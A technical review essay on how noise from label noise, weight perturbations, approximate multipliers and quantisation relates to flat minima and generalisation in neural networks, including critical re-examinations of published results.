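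The derivation ignores higher-order effects of the noise and uses one average noise scale for all the weights, so Cattaneo and Shigida present it only as a guide to the direction of the effect. They first tested it on a small transformer trained on repeated passes over WikiText-2 until it overfitted. With small batches, a higher β₂ mostly improved the best perplexity on held-out text, and the effect gradually reversed as the batches grew.

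Their advice for small batches therefore agrees with that of Marek and colleagues, who recommend raising β₂ to make the running average less noisy. If raising β₂ improves small-batch training, the improvement could come from better optimisation, regularisation or both.

The effect of β₂ also reversed between small and large batches in a Llama-3 model with 280 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens. Training never repeated a batch, so there was no overfitting for noise to reduce. Cattaneo and Shigida suggest that sharpness could still matter after training, because other studies have linked it to how much a language model forgets during further training and how much accuracy it loses when developers round its weights.

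## Noise on labels and the search for flat minima

A simple argument suggests that random noise on the labels cannot improve a network trained with squared error. Suppose each training step adds fresh noise ε, with mean 0 and variance σ², to the target y. Averaged over the noise, the loss for an output f is

E[½(f − (y + ε))²] = ½(f − y)² + ½σ²

The extra term is the same for all weights, so the noise does not move the minimum. An therefore concluded in 1996 that weak output noise "cannot improve generalization". Yet in later experiments, networks trained with fresh label noise classified new images much better than networks trained without it.

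Both findings can be right because many settings of a large network's weights fit its training data perfectly. The average loss is equally low at all of these settings, but the noise keeps moving the weights from one to another and tends to move them in a particular direction.

### How label noise moves the weights

Take the model f = uv with a single training example whose target is 1. Any weights with uv = 1 fit it perfectly, including (4, 0.25) and (1, 1). Let r be the residual, the output minus the (possibly noisy) target. A gradient step on ½r² changes u by −ηrv and v by −ηru, so the squared weights become

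u² − 2ηruv + η²r²v²

v² − 2ηruv + η²r²u²

The middle terms are equal, so they cancel when we subtract the second line from the first. Each step therefore multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r².

Without noise, the residual soon falls to zero and the weights stop changing. With η = 0.01 and a start at (u, v) = (4, 0.5), u² − v² shrinks by only about 0.03% before the weights fit the data perfectly.

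Adding noise of +1 or −1 to the target at every step keeps the residual r from vanishing. r² averages about 1, so each step removes about 0.01% of u² − v², and this difference halves roughly every 7,000 steps. At a perfect fit the Hessian trace is u² + v², which starts at about 16 for (4, 0.25). It falls to about 8 after 7,000 steps and 2.05 after 35,000, close to its lowest possible value of 2 at (1, 1).

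The drift does not average out because it depends on r², which is positive whether the noise is positive or negative. But the noise has to keep changing, because if the target were permanently 2, the weights would stop moving once uv = 2.

### The penalty in larger networks

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found the same effect in networks of any width and depth with smooth activations. They noted that An had analysed label noise but not in enough detail to notice it. The noise acts like a penalty on

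(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for training example i. With the loss used above, this equals the Hessian trace at any perfect fit. Blanc and colleagues proved that label noise drives the weights away from a perfect fit if they can lower this quantity, to first order, without disturbing the fit. For a small learning rate, the weights very probably move a distance of order η^0.4 within η^−1.6 steps. With η = 0.001 that is about 0.06 in 63,000 steps, leaving out a constant.

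The noise scatters the weights around the fit. The gradient pulls them back in directions that change the predictions on the training data, but not along the set of perfect fits, so the small average push from the scatter accumulates there. This push is of order η² per step, compared with η for an ordinary gradient step. Training therefore fits the data quickly, then moves much more slowly to a simpler fit.

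In one experiment, the task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error reached zero with and without label noise, but test error did so only with noise. In another, a two-layer network fitted a curve through points on a plane, and label noise reduced the curve's length from about 5.2 to 4.3. The effect disappears if only one layer is trainable, because the output is then linear in the trainable weights, so ∇f(xᵢ) is the same for all values of those weights and the penalty is constant.

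Blanc and colleagues' theorem covers only a short distance from one perfect fit. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the weights much further. Starting near a perfect fit, SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, of the training loss plus

(ησ²/B) Σᵢ −(1/2η) log(1 − ηcᵢ/2)

Here B is the batch size and the cᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss in its main directions. For a small learning rate, the sum is about a quarter of the Hessian trace. In the uv model, gradient descent on this penalty shrinks u² − v² by a fraction η²σ² per step, which matches the exact calculation.

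Larger learning rates also weight the penalty more heavily towards the sharpest directions. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 1 contributes 0.26 to the sum, about a quarter of its value. A curvature of 19, just below the stability limit of 20, contributes 15 rather than 4.75, a quarter of 19. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, strengthens the whole penalty, tenfold at the common setting of 0.9.

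Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could improve networks that fit their training data perfectly but generalise poorly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy in two ways. Full-batch gradient descent gave a test accuracy of 76%, and training on random labels before the true ones gave 48%. They then continued training both networks with SGD, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it. In three runs from each starting point, the Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose.

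However, the experiment used cross-entropy, and random flips change the average of that loss. With two classes and 20% flips, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 80%, whereas the original loss keeps falling as that probability rises. The flips therefore include label smoothing, an explicit regulariser. To isolate the effect of randomness, one would have to train a network on the averaged labels without flipping.

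### Why the kind of noise matters

Label noise also worked much better than Gaussian noise on the weights in a model studied by HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*. The model predicts

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ²xⱼ

from d inputs, of which only k matter, and it has far fewer than d training examples. HaoChen and colleagues proved that SGD with label noise recovers the true weights to any desired accuracy, with probability at least 0.9, from roughly k² examples. The starting weights can be arbitrarily large, but the noise must be strong and the learning rate has to fall in three stages. An explicit lasso penalty on the vⱼ² needs only about k examples, so label noise beats plain gradient descent here but not the best explicit regulariser.

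Label noise shrinks irrelevant weights because its effect on vⱼ is proportional to vⱼ. For example, a weight might start at 1 and randomly grow or shrink by 50% at each step. One change of each kind leaves 0.75, so after 100 steps the typical weight is below a millionth. The average is still 1, because a few runs produce enormous values. If each step instead adds or subtracts 0.5 regardless of the weight's size, the weight is typically about 5 away from its starting point after 100 steps. In the full model, the gradient maintains the weights needed to fit the data, and the noise shrinks the rest.

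Gaussian noise does not remove the unneeded weights. HaoChen and colleagues proved that, with at most a third as many examples as weights, it fails even when all the true weights are zero. The weights never settle into a stable distribution. Zero is the flattest minimum, but so many other perfect fits are only slightly sharper that the weights drift away from zero among them.

Label noise also helped more than Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When the image network VGG-19 was trained with large batches, label noise improved the validation error by around 15%, matching small-batch training, while Gaussian noise of the best strength improved it by around 2%. The gain from label noise may be so large partly because the large-batch network was not fully trained, as in Geiping and colleagues' first full-batch runs.

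Independent noise on the weights has another drawback, which Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, found a way to avoid. When each update adds a new random disturbance, the disturbances accumulate. After 100 steps along a direction with no gradient, their variance is 100 times that of a single one. Orvieto and colleagues subtract the previous disturbance whenever they add a new one:

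w → w − η∇L(w) + ξ_new − ξ_old

The total displacement is then the latest disturbance minus the first, so its variance is twice that of a single disturbance, however long training lasts. Substituting z = w − ξ gives gradient descent on z, with each gradient computed at z + ξ. This is ordinary weight noise, which adds the usual penalty on the trace of the Hessian.

They compared the two kinds of noise on the loss ½v²‖u‖², where v is one weight and u is a list of d weights. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, and its Hessian trace is ‖u‖². In a simulation with d = 100, anticorrelated noise reduced ‖u‖² to less than a quarter of its starting value, while independent noise more than quadrupled it. They also give a theorem to this effect for suitably weak noise. (For a factor of four, the theorem asks for at least 32 weights in u, but the last step of the printed proof requires 512.)

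Training with anticorrelated noise also led to flatter minima and better test results in three learning problems. The smallest was a sparse regression with 40 examples and 100 weights, and the largest was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 7,500 images. When Orvieto and colleagues added anticorrelated noise after this network had converged, its accuracy rose close to that of SGD with batches of 128. Independent noise did not match this at any strength they tried. They tuned the noise carefully but used a learning rate of 0.05 for all methods, so the exact network, trained without noise, was not fully tuned.

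### Flatter weights with the same predictions

All these results link noise to a lower Hessian trace. To explain better test accuracy, we also need the flat-minima hypothesis, which says that flatter minima generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed it in the 1990s, arguing that a flat minimum does not require precise weights. Some upper bounds on the test loss contain the term (s²/2) tr(H), but they also contain terms for the size of the weights or their distance from a reference point, so a lower trace alone does not guarantee a lower test loss.

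The uv model shows that a flatter minimum need not generalise better. If the model multiplies an input x by uv, the weights (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) give the same prediction for every input, so label noise lowered the trace from 16 to 2 without changing the test error. The weights (100, 0.01) have a trace of 10,000 and are just as accurate. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 and constructed very sharp networks that generalise well.

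Flatness can still matter when it favours a different predictor. Suppose a model has a pair of weights for each input j, which multiply to give the overall weight βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, lowering the trace acts like the lasso penalty Σ|βⱼ|, as does weight noise in such a model. This helps if only a few inputs matter.

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling cannot change. Adaptive sharpness disturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the uv model, independent relative disturbances of variance s² raise the average loss by about s² at both (4, 0.25) and (1, 1).

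*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper model in every pair has the higher error, and −1 if the sharper model in every pair has the lower error.

| Models | Number | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
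|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image-and-text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction; negative on sketches and other unusual images |
| BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | 50 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | Up to 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
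| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Up to 200 | No strong positive correlation; −0.68 for one version |

Sharpness did not correlate with generalisation on ImageNet, even though test errors there varied from 21.8% to 37.2%. The flattest models did not reliably generalise best. Sharpness instead varied with the learning rate, which helps generalisation in some settings and harms it in others. For instance, a high learning rate during fine-tuning can destroy useful features the model has already learned.

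The ResNet results are partly consistent with the hypothesis. Among networks trained with the same image alterations, sharper ones had clearly higher test error. This comparison is closer to a test of what noise does with everything else fixed. The relationship broke down only between networks trained with different alterations.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also argued that no single measure of sharpness can suit all data. In the model with paired weights, one version of average adaptive sharpness equals Σ|βⱼ|, which is a good guide to generalisation when few inputs matter. The worst-case version equals the largest |βⱼ|, which suits problems where all inputs matter about equally. In 200 such models trained on a sparse problem, the average version had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while the worst-case version could even correlate negatively with it.

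### Evidence in favour, and a flat network that memorises

Defenders of the hypothesis point to wider comparisons and to methods that seek flat minima. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures in 2019 and found that sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. They used convolutional networks trained on small image datasets, and other researchers have criticised their method of comparison for hiding cases where a measure fails.

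*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It does this by approximately minimising the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. SAM has improved accuracy on many tasks, which is stronger evidence that flatness helps generalisation than a correlation would be, because it comes from an intervention. But SAM may also change the network in ways other than reducing sharpness.

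Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, give evidence that whether the flattest minima generalise depends on the network's architecture. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. For a two-layer network whose hidden units have no bias (a constant added to a unit's input), they prove that all the flattest perfect fits to the training set generalise once there are somewhat more than d examples. With biases, one of the flattest perfect fits memorises the training set.

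In the memorising network, each hidden unit responds to one training example and to no other input. If its activation is h and its output weight is a, the squared length of the gradient for that example is

h² + a²(d + 1)

The product ah must equal the label, so the smallest possible value is 2√(d + 1). Using several units to produce the label cannot reduce it. The memorising network reaches this minimum for every training example, so no perfect fit is flatter. With d = 30 and 100 examples, the network fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. A unit without a bias cannot single out one input in this way, because it responds to one of every two opposite inputs unless its total input is zero.

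In experiments, SAM with a batch size of one failed to generalise when the network had biases. When the network also rescaled its hidden outputs to a fixed overall length, SAM found fits that generalised, although some of the flattest fits again only memorised the training data. Flatness therefore cannot explain why SAM found the equally flat fits that generalised, and Wen and colleagues conclude that some other, unknown mechanism must contribute.

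More recent work keeps looking for a better measure. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) presents one that, according to its title, correlates strongly with generalisation. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, measures how much a trained network's outputs vary when small random disturbances act on its weights. If J lists the output's sensitivity to each weight and C is the covariance of the disturbances, this variance is approximately

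tr(E[JᵀJ] C)

The formula treats the network and the noise separately, so different choices of C can describe label noise, batch noise and rounding. With equal noise on all weights, it gives s²(u² + v²) for the uv model at x = 1, so it has the same problem with rescaling as the Hessian trace. For label noise, Arpit derives C from the network itself, and in this example the result is then the same for any u and v with the same product.

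Arpit proved that in very wide networks, under equal noise on all weights, the variance on training inputs approaches the variance on new inputs, so one can estimate the latter without test data. The theorem holds whether or not the network generalises well, so it does not by itself support the flat-minima hypothesis. In the experiments, lower variance went with lower test loss once the training loss was low, but typically with higher test loss while the training loss was still high.

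### A language model that collapses when rounded to 4 bits

If flat minima tolerate imprecise weights, a network at a flat minimum should also tolerate having its weights rounded. *When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Armstrong took 154 versions of the language model Pythia-160m, saved at different points in its training, and rounded the weights of each to 4 bits, which allows 16 levels within each group of 128 weights, and separately to 8 bits. The table shows how much the rounding raised perplexity on held-out text.

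| Training step | Perplexity before rounding | Increase with 4 bits | Increase with 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

From step 77,000 on, the unrounded model's quality hardly changed, while its 4-bit version became useless. Extreme weights do not seem to be the cause, because they became less common as the damage grew. Armstrong concludes that a minimum can be flat and still be incompatible with the coarse 4-bit grid.

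The study asserts that the curvature was close to zero but reports no measurement of it. It does show a flat training curve, meaning that the loss stopped changing over time, but this is little evidence of how fast the loss would rise if the weights were moved.

Armstrong also argues that the resistance to 8-bit rounding points to a problem specific to the 4-bit grid, but an ordinary curved minimum would produce a similar difference. At the final step, 4-bit rounding raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 1.82 and 8-bit rounding raised it by 0.0079, a ratio of about 230. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the disturbance. Over the same range of weights, 8-bit steps are about 17 times as fine as 4-bit steps, which would give a ratio of up to about 290. The damage from 8-bit rounding also grew about sevenfold after step 77,000. This growth and the ratio both suggest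 that the model became more sensitive to disturbances in general, or that the rounding errors grew.

Armstrong then resumed training from step 70,000 to see whether perturbing the weights would help, using three seeds per schedule. After 30,000 more steps, 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 12.3% with the normal learning-rate schedule and by 16.7% with repeated jumps back to the maximum rate. A schedule with short, stronger bursts reduced the average increase between bursts from 7.7% to 5.3%, but perplexity before rounding ended at 76 instead of 44. These runs used only about 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 2 million in the original training, and even the normal schedule did not reproduce the 47% increase seen in the original model at the same step.

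## Cheap multipliers that make arithmetic errors

An approximate multiplier gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same two numbers, unlike dropout masks, random batches and label noise, which change from one training step to the next. Ansari and colleagues suspected that the multiplier's errors can still act like noise and make a network more accurate.

### A circuit that multiplies 3 by 3 and gets 7

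The simplest example is a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, each of which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The product 3 × 3 = 9 needs four binary digits (1001), while the other products are at most 6 and need only three. A simpler circuit outputs 111, or 7, for 3 × 3, so it needs only three output bits. It is correct for the other 15 pairs of inputs.

Engineers can combine such blocks into larger multipliers that do long multiplication in base 4. The number 15 is 33 in base 4, so 15 × 15 breaks down into four products of 3 × 3, with place values of 16, 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 25. Exact blocks give 9 × 25 = 225, while the approximate ones give 7 × 25 = 175. With 8-bit numbers, the answer is too small whenever both inputs contain a 3 in base 4, which happens for about 47% of all pairs.

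Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Low Error-Rate Approximate Multiplier Design for DNNs with Hardware-Driven Co-Optimization*, found that an 8-bit approximate multiplier used 35% less power than an exact one. Using it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.09% to 36.23% in LeNet, a small image network, and from 93.51% to 11.47% in the much larger VGG16.

Other hand-made designs ignore the lowest digits of the inputs or skip some of the intermediate sums. A computer can also search for designs by starting with exact circuits, randomly changing their gates and connections, and keeping variants that use few resources and whose errors stay within a limit. Ansari and colleagues found that most of their hand-made designs always erred in the same direction. Most of the designs found by computer search overestimated some products and underestimated others, so their errors partly cancelled when the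 network added up the products.

### How a wrong product resembles a disturbed weight

Suppose an approximate multiplier returns xw + Δ(x, w) for an input x and a weight w, where Δ is its error. Ansari and colleagues rewrote the sum that a unit computes as

Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢ + Δ(xᵢ, wᵢ)) = Σᵢ xᵢ (wᵢ + Δ(xᵢ, wᵢ)/xᵢ)

A unit that uses an inexact multiplier gives the same output as an exact unit with slightly different weights. Random weight noise can act as a penalty and improve generalisation. One hypothesis is that the multiplier's errors sometimes do the same.

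However, the disturbance depends on the input and is always the same for a given weight and input. In the 2-bit circuit, a weight of 3 acts as 3 when the input is 1 or 2, but as 2⅓ when the input is 3. Training can adapt to such a regular error. Ansari and colleagues acknowledged that their formula does not match the usual definitions of weight noise, because Δ is an unknown function that differs between designs.

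More recent work uses this regularity, which pure noise would lack, to improve retraining. Most retraining methods calculate gradients as if the multiplier were exact. *Gradient Estimation Methods of Approximate Multipliers for High-Accuracy Retraining* (Meng, Burleson and De Micheli, 2025) instead uses tables that describe how each approximate product responds to its inputs. This improved accuracy after retraining by an average of 3.83% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

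The formula also fails when the input is zero, because no change to the weight can then account for an error in the product. In *Design of Power-Efficient Approximate Multipliers for Approximate Artificial Neural Networks*, Mrazek, Sarwar and colleagues tested a small digit-recognition network where more than 80% of the multiplications involved a zero. When they added random errors of up to 5.2% of the largest possible product to every product, the errors on products with zero accumulated, and accuracy fell from 94.16% to 10.77%, or about chance. When they added errors only to products without a zero, accuracy was 94.20%.

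### The study of 600 designs

Ansari and colleagues tested 500 evolved and 100 hand-made approximate multipliers in two networks. The first had 300 hidden units and classified handwritten digits from MNIST (10,000 test images). The second was LeNet-5, which classified photographs of house numbers from SVHN (26,032 test images). The researchers trained each network with exact multipliers, swapped in an approximate one, retrained for five steps and measured the accuracy with the approximate multiplier still in place.

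They retrained only once per design, arguing that repeating the simulation would give the same results because every run began with the same trained weights and involved no randomness. Results from one set of trained weights do not show whether a design would also help a network trained from different random weights.

A few designs beat the exact multiplier, and the abstract reports an improvement of up to 0.63%. *Hardware-Efficient Approximate Arithmetic Circuits for Deep Learning and Other Computation-Intensive Applications* (Ansari, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, lists much smaller gains for the five recommended designs. The researchers chose these five for their low energy use from the designs that beat the exact multiplier in both networks.

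| Multiplier | Power (microwatts) | Share of products that are wrong | MNIST accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 176.9 | 0% | 97.69% | 86.93% |
| mul8-350 | 43.4 | 99.0% | 97.70% | 87.00% |
| mul8-439 | 44.0 | 97.8% | 97.71% | 86.96% |
| mul8-120 | 44.3 | 98.5% | 97.70% | 87.00% |
| mul8-183 | 46.5 | 97.2% | 97.70% | 86.98% |
| mul8-134 | 46.7 | 93.9% | 97.72% | 86.95% |

Almost every product is wrong, but usually by little. For mul8-350, the typical error is 123, while products can be as large as 65,025.

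The abstract reports the 0.63% gain alongside savings of 71.45% in energy and 61.55% in area, but those savings come from a unit built with mul8-350, which gained only 0.01 points on MNIST and 0.07 on SVHN. Matching the exact network's accuracy with a quarter of the power is useful, but it shows only that the network tolerates the errors.

### The evidence for the noise explanation

To test their hypothesis, Ansari and colleagues added Gaussian noise to exact products in the MNIST network during training and testing, and averaged ten runs at each noise level. Small amounts of noise raised accuracy slightly and large amounts lowered it. Accuracy also dropped when they biased the noise by making the products 10% too large or too small on average.

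The noise was proportional to each product, so it was equivalent to noise proportional to each weight. Dropout in a linear model is noise of the same kind. The successful approximate designs had an average noise level of 2.61%, which gives a variance of 0.0261² = 0.00068 times the squared weight. Dropping about one input in 1,500 would produce the same variance. This is an extremely weak regulariser, although it might have some effect in a network with no other regularisation.

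The control shows that a little random noise can help this network, but it does not test whether fixed errors work the same way, because the noise was not matched to the errors of any successful design.

Ansari and colleagues also looked for properties that distinguish the successful designs. The variance of the error was the best predictor, and was on average 20 times as large in the unsuccessful designs. Every successful design overestimated some products and underestimated others. Using these error statistics, a classifier predicted with almost 86% accuracy which of 100 unseen designs would beat the exact multiplier.

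The same pattern would appear if none of the designs helped. Nearly all the designs with large or one-sided errors would do worse than the exact multiplier, while those with tiny, balanced errors would perform about as well as it, and roughly half of these would come out slightly ahead by chance. The designs that beat the exact multiplier would therefore have smaller and more balanced errors than those that did worse.

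A check on AlexNet, a larger network for the ImageNet photo collection, provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers retrained it for ten steps with each of 14 designs, and the classifier was right about 13 of them. Six of the seven predicted winners beat the exact multiplier, and the seventh was 0.41 points behind. If each had an even chance of winning, there would be a roughly 6% chance of six or more wins. However, all seven were compared with the same network using the exact multiplier, so a poor result for that network would have helped all of them.

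### Whether the exact network had the same retraining

The approximate networks had five more training steps than the original network. Ansari and colleagues do not say whether the exact accuracies in the table include the same extra steps. For another comparison, they retrained networks with exact multipliers of 4 to 12 bits, so the baseline may have had the extra steps too. If it did not, some of the gains could come from longer training.

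In *FAME*, Saha, Amirafshar and colleagues (2026) retrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with exact multiplication but restricted most of its weights to between 12 and 80 possible values. Accuracy still rose by an average of 0.28 points over the original network, four times the largest gain in the table above.

One of Saha and colleagues' finished networks scored 69.96% on an approximate multiplier, compared with 69.76% for the original network. The gain must have come from the retraining, not from arithmetic errors, because they had rounded the weights to values for which this multiplier gives exact products.

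### How much the best of 600 designs would gain by luck

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two networks tested on the same n images is about √D/n, where D is the number of images that exactly one of them gets right. Ansari and colleagues do not report D, so we have to assume a value.

Suppose that all 600 designs are truly as accurate as the exact multiplier and that their measured gains are independent. The largest of 600 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.1 standard errors above the mean. For SVHN, this gives:

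| Share of images that only one network gets right | D | Standard error (points) | Typical best gain by luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 260 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 3% | 781 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 2,603 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Luck in the choice of test images could therefore produce a gain of 0.63 points only if the networks differed on more than 10% of the images. That seems high for networks retrained briefly from the same weights, so luck probably cannot explain the whole gain, though it could explain a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

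These estimates are somewhat too high because they assume independence. All the designs began with the same network, many are variants of one another, and some are clearly worse than the exact multiplier. But reducing the number of designs to 100 lowers the factor only from 3.1 to 2.5. Chance variation in the exact network's result also matters, because it shifts all 600 gains in the same direction.

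The researchers did not choose the five recommended designs for the size of their gains, so the best-of-600 figure does not apply to them, but their gains are still too small to be convincing. On MNIST, the gains are between one and three images. Even if the two networks differed on only three images and the approximate one got all three right, the standard error would be √3, or about 1.7 images, so the gain would be less than twice its standard error. On SVHN, the largest gain is about 18 images, which is at least twice its standard error only if the networks differ on no more than 81 of the 26,032 images.

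Winning in both networks adds little. If each design had an even chance in each network, a quarter of them would win twice.

### Similar gains without any retraining

*Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits in Design of Hardware Accelerators* used approximate multipliers in trained networks without retraining them, so the errors cannot have acted as a regulariser. Some designs still gave higher accuracy than the exact 8-bit multiplier. The table shows the differences in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, for two designs in ResNets of eight depths.

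| Layers | Evolved design (88% of exact power) | Hand-made design (91% of exact power) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | +0.01 |
| 14 | +0.18 | +0.26 |
| 20 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| 26 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| 32 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| 38 | −0.28 | +0.07 |
| 44 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| 50 | −0.23 | −0.15 |

The largest gain for any design in *Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits* was 0.29 points, several times the gains of the five recommended designs. Gains turn into losses, and losses into gains, from one depth to the next, which suggests that small errors mostly move borderline images into or out of the correct class. The hand-made design leaves out some intermediate sums, so its products are never too large, yet it beat the exact multiplier in six of the eight networks. This does not fit well with the claim that a design must err in both directions to beat the exact multiplier, although these gains may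 also be luck.

### Later results in training and retraining

*Deep Learning Training with Simulated Approximate Multipliers* simulated multiplier errors throughout training, using a variant of VGG on CIFAR-10. The researchers generated a matrix of random errors with a mean near zero for each layer and multiplied the weights by it during training. They removed the errors for testing.

| Average size of error | Test accuracy |
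|---|---|
| 0% | 93.60% |
| 1.2% | 93.59% |
| 2.4% | 93.35% |
| 4.8% | 93.11% |
| 9.6% | 93.00% |
| 19.2% | 92.23% |
| 38.2% | 65.65% |

No error level improved accuracy, not even those close to the 2.61% of Ansari's successful designs. This may be because the network already had weight decay and strong dropout, so more regularisation could add little. Testing without the error matrix may also have lowered accuracy, because the weights can adapt to the matrix if it stays the same throughout training. Training with exact multipliers for the last 9 to 49 of the 200 passes brought accuracy back to within 0.02 points of the exact network's for errors of up to 9.6%.

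Lu and colleagues' best approximate multiplier scored 77.00% on CIFAR-10 in an enlarged LeNet, compared with 76.80% for the exact multiplier. The difference is 20 images out of 10,000, which is only one standard error if the two networks differ on 400 images. In the other four networks tested on CIFAR-10, the same design was less accurate than the exact multiplier, by between 0.31 points (AlexNet) and 1.91 points (VGG16).

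More recent studies mostly aim to limit the loss of accuracy. In *Low Power Approximate Multiplier Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, Jaswal, Krishna and Srinivasu (2025) presented a multiplier that is wrong for only 7% of input pairs. LeNet-5 classified 96.45% of handwritten digits correctly with this multiplier and 98.24% with the exact one, though the test set had only 500 images. When Saha and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with ordinary 8-bit weights and ran it on an approximate multiplier, its ImageNet accuracy was 17.1 points below the original network's. Restricting the weights to values that the multiplier handles well reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

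### Which errors do harm

Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, analysed how errors build up when a network adds m products. If each error has mean μ and variance σ², and the errors are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of the sum is

mσ² + m²μ²

The part due to bias grows with the square of m. For a sum of 576 products, typical of the networks studied, a bias of only σ/24 adds as much error as the random scatter.

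This explains why designs with one-sided errors do so badly. *Leveraging Highly Approximated Multipliers in DNN Inference* (Zervakis, Frustaci and colleagues, 2024) examines a multiplier that ignores the two lowest bits of one input. For random 8-bit numbers, its products are too small by 191 on average, with a standard deviation of 198. When 576 products are added up, the average error grows to about 110,000, but the standard deviation to only about 4,750.

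Most of this error is easy to correct. Each product is too small by the weight times the value of the ignored bits. Zervakis and colleagues add up the ignored values, multiply the total by the average weight and add the result to the sum. This removes the average error and reduces how much the errors vary, and it requires only one extra multiplication and some additions. With such corrections, the average loss of accuracy across several kinds of multiplier stayed below 1% without retraining, and power use fell by 45%.

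In a hardware test by Alahakoon and colleagues, accuracy depended on the scatter of the multiplier's errors, although they conclude that bias is the main cause of damage. They ran an image network on a multiplier with an adjustable correction. The setting with almost no bias gave 75.8% accuracy. The best setting had a larger bias but gave 77.5%, because the standard deviation of its errors was smaller. For a sum of 576 products at that setting, the scatter term in their formula is about 3,000 times the bias term. This agrees with Ansari's finding that variance was the best predictor of success among the 600 designs. Across all the settings, accuracy rose almost steadily as the scatter fell, with no sign that more noise helped.

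None of these later studies uses several random seeds and an equally retrained exact network to repeat Ansari's comparison, and apparently no other study does either. Detecting gains as small as those of the recommended designs would take many runs. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, measuring a gain of 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.025 points would take about 70 runs of each network.

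## Weights stored with few bits

Computers usually store each weight of a neural network in 16 or 32 bits. Quantisation saves memory by using fewer bits and rounding each weight to one of the values they allow, which number only 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. Like an approximate multiplier, it always makes the same error on the same number. Many researchers still treat the error as noise, and some credit it with better generalisation.

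### Rounding error as noise

Suppose the levels are a distance d apart and each weight moves to the nearest one. The error e then lies between −d/2 and d/2. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, its mean is zero, and averaging e² over the range gives a variance of

d²/12

Putting this variance into the earlier formula for weight noise, (s²/2) tr(H), gives a predicted rise in the loss of

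(d²/24) tr(H)

A 4-bit grid with 15 levels from −0.7 to 0.7 has a spacing d of 0.1. Designers often leave one of the 16 levels unused to keep the grid symmetric. At a minimum with a Hessian trace of 100, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.042. An 8-bit grid over the same range has a spacing of 0.0055, which lowers the predicted rise to 0.00013.

The formula describes an average over many random draws, but rounding is deterministic, so a trained network has only one pattern of rounding errors. The network's loss matches the formula's prediction only if those errors are largely unrelated to one another and to the slope of the loss.

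Random rounding avoids this problem. On the 4-bit grid, it would round a weight of 0.26 to 0.3 with probability 0.6 and to 0.2 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.26. The variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the weight's distance above the lower level as a fraction of the spacing d. This averages d²/6 over all positions, so random rounding is noisier than rounding to the nearest level.

Storing weights with few bits also limits what a network can represent. If each weight must be −1, 0 or 1, a unit that needs weights of 1 and 0.1 has to round the 0.1 down to 0 or up to 1, which is ten times too large. This restriction might regularise the network, but it limits the model rather than adding noise.

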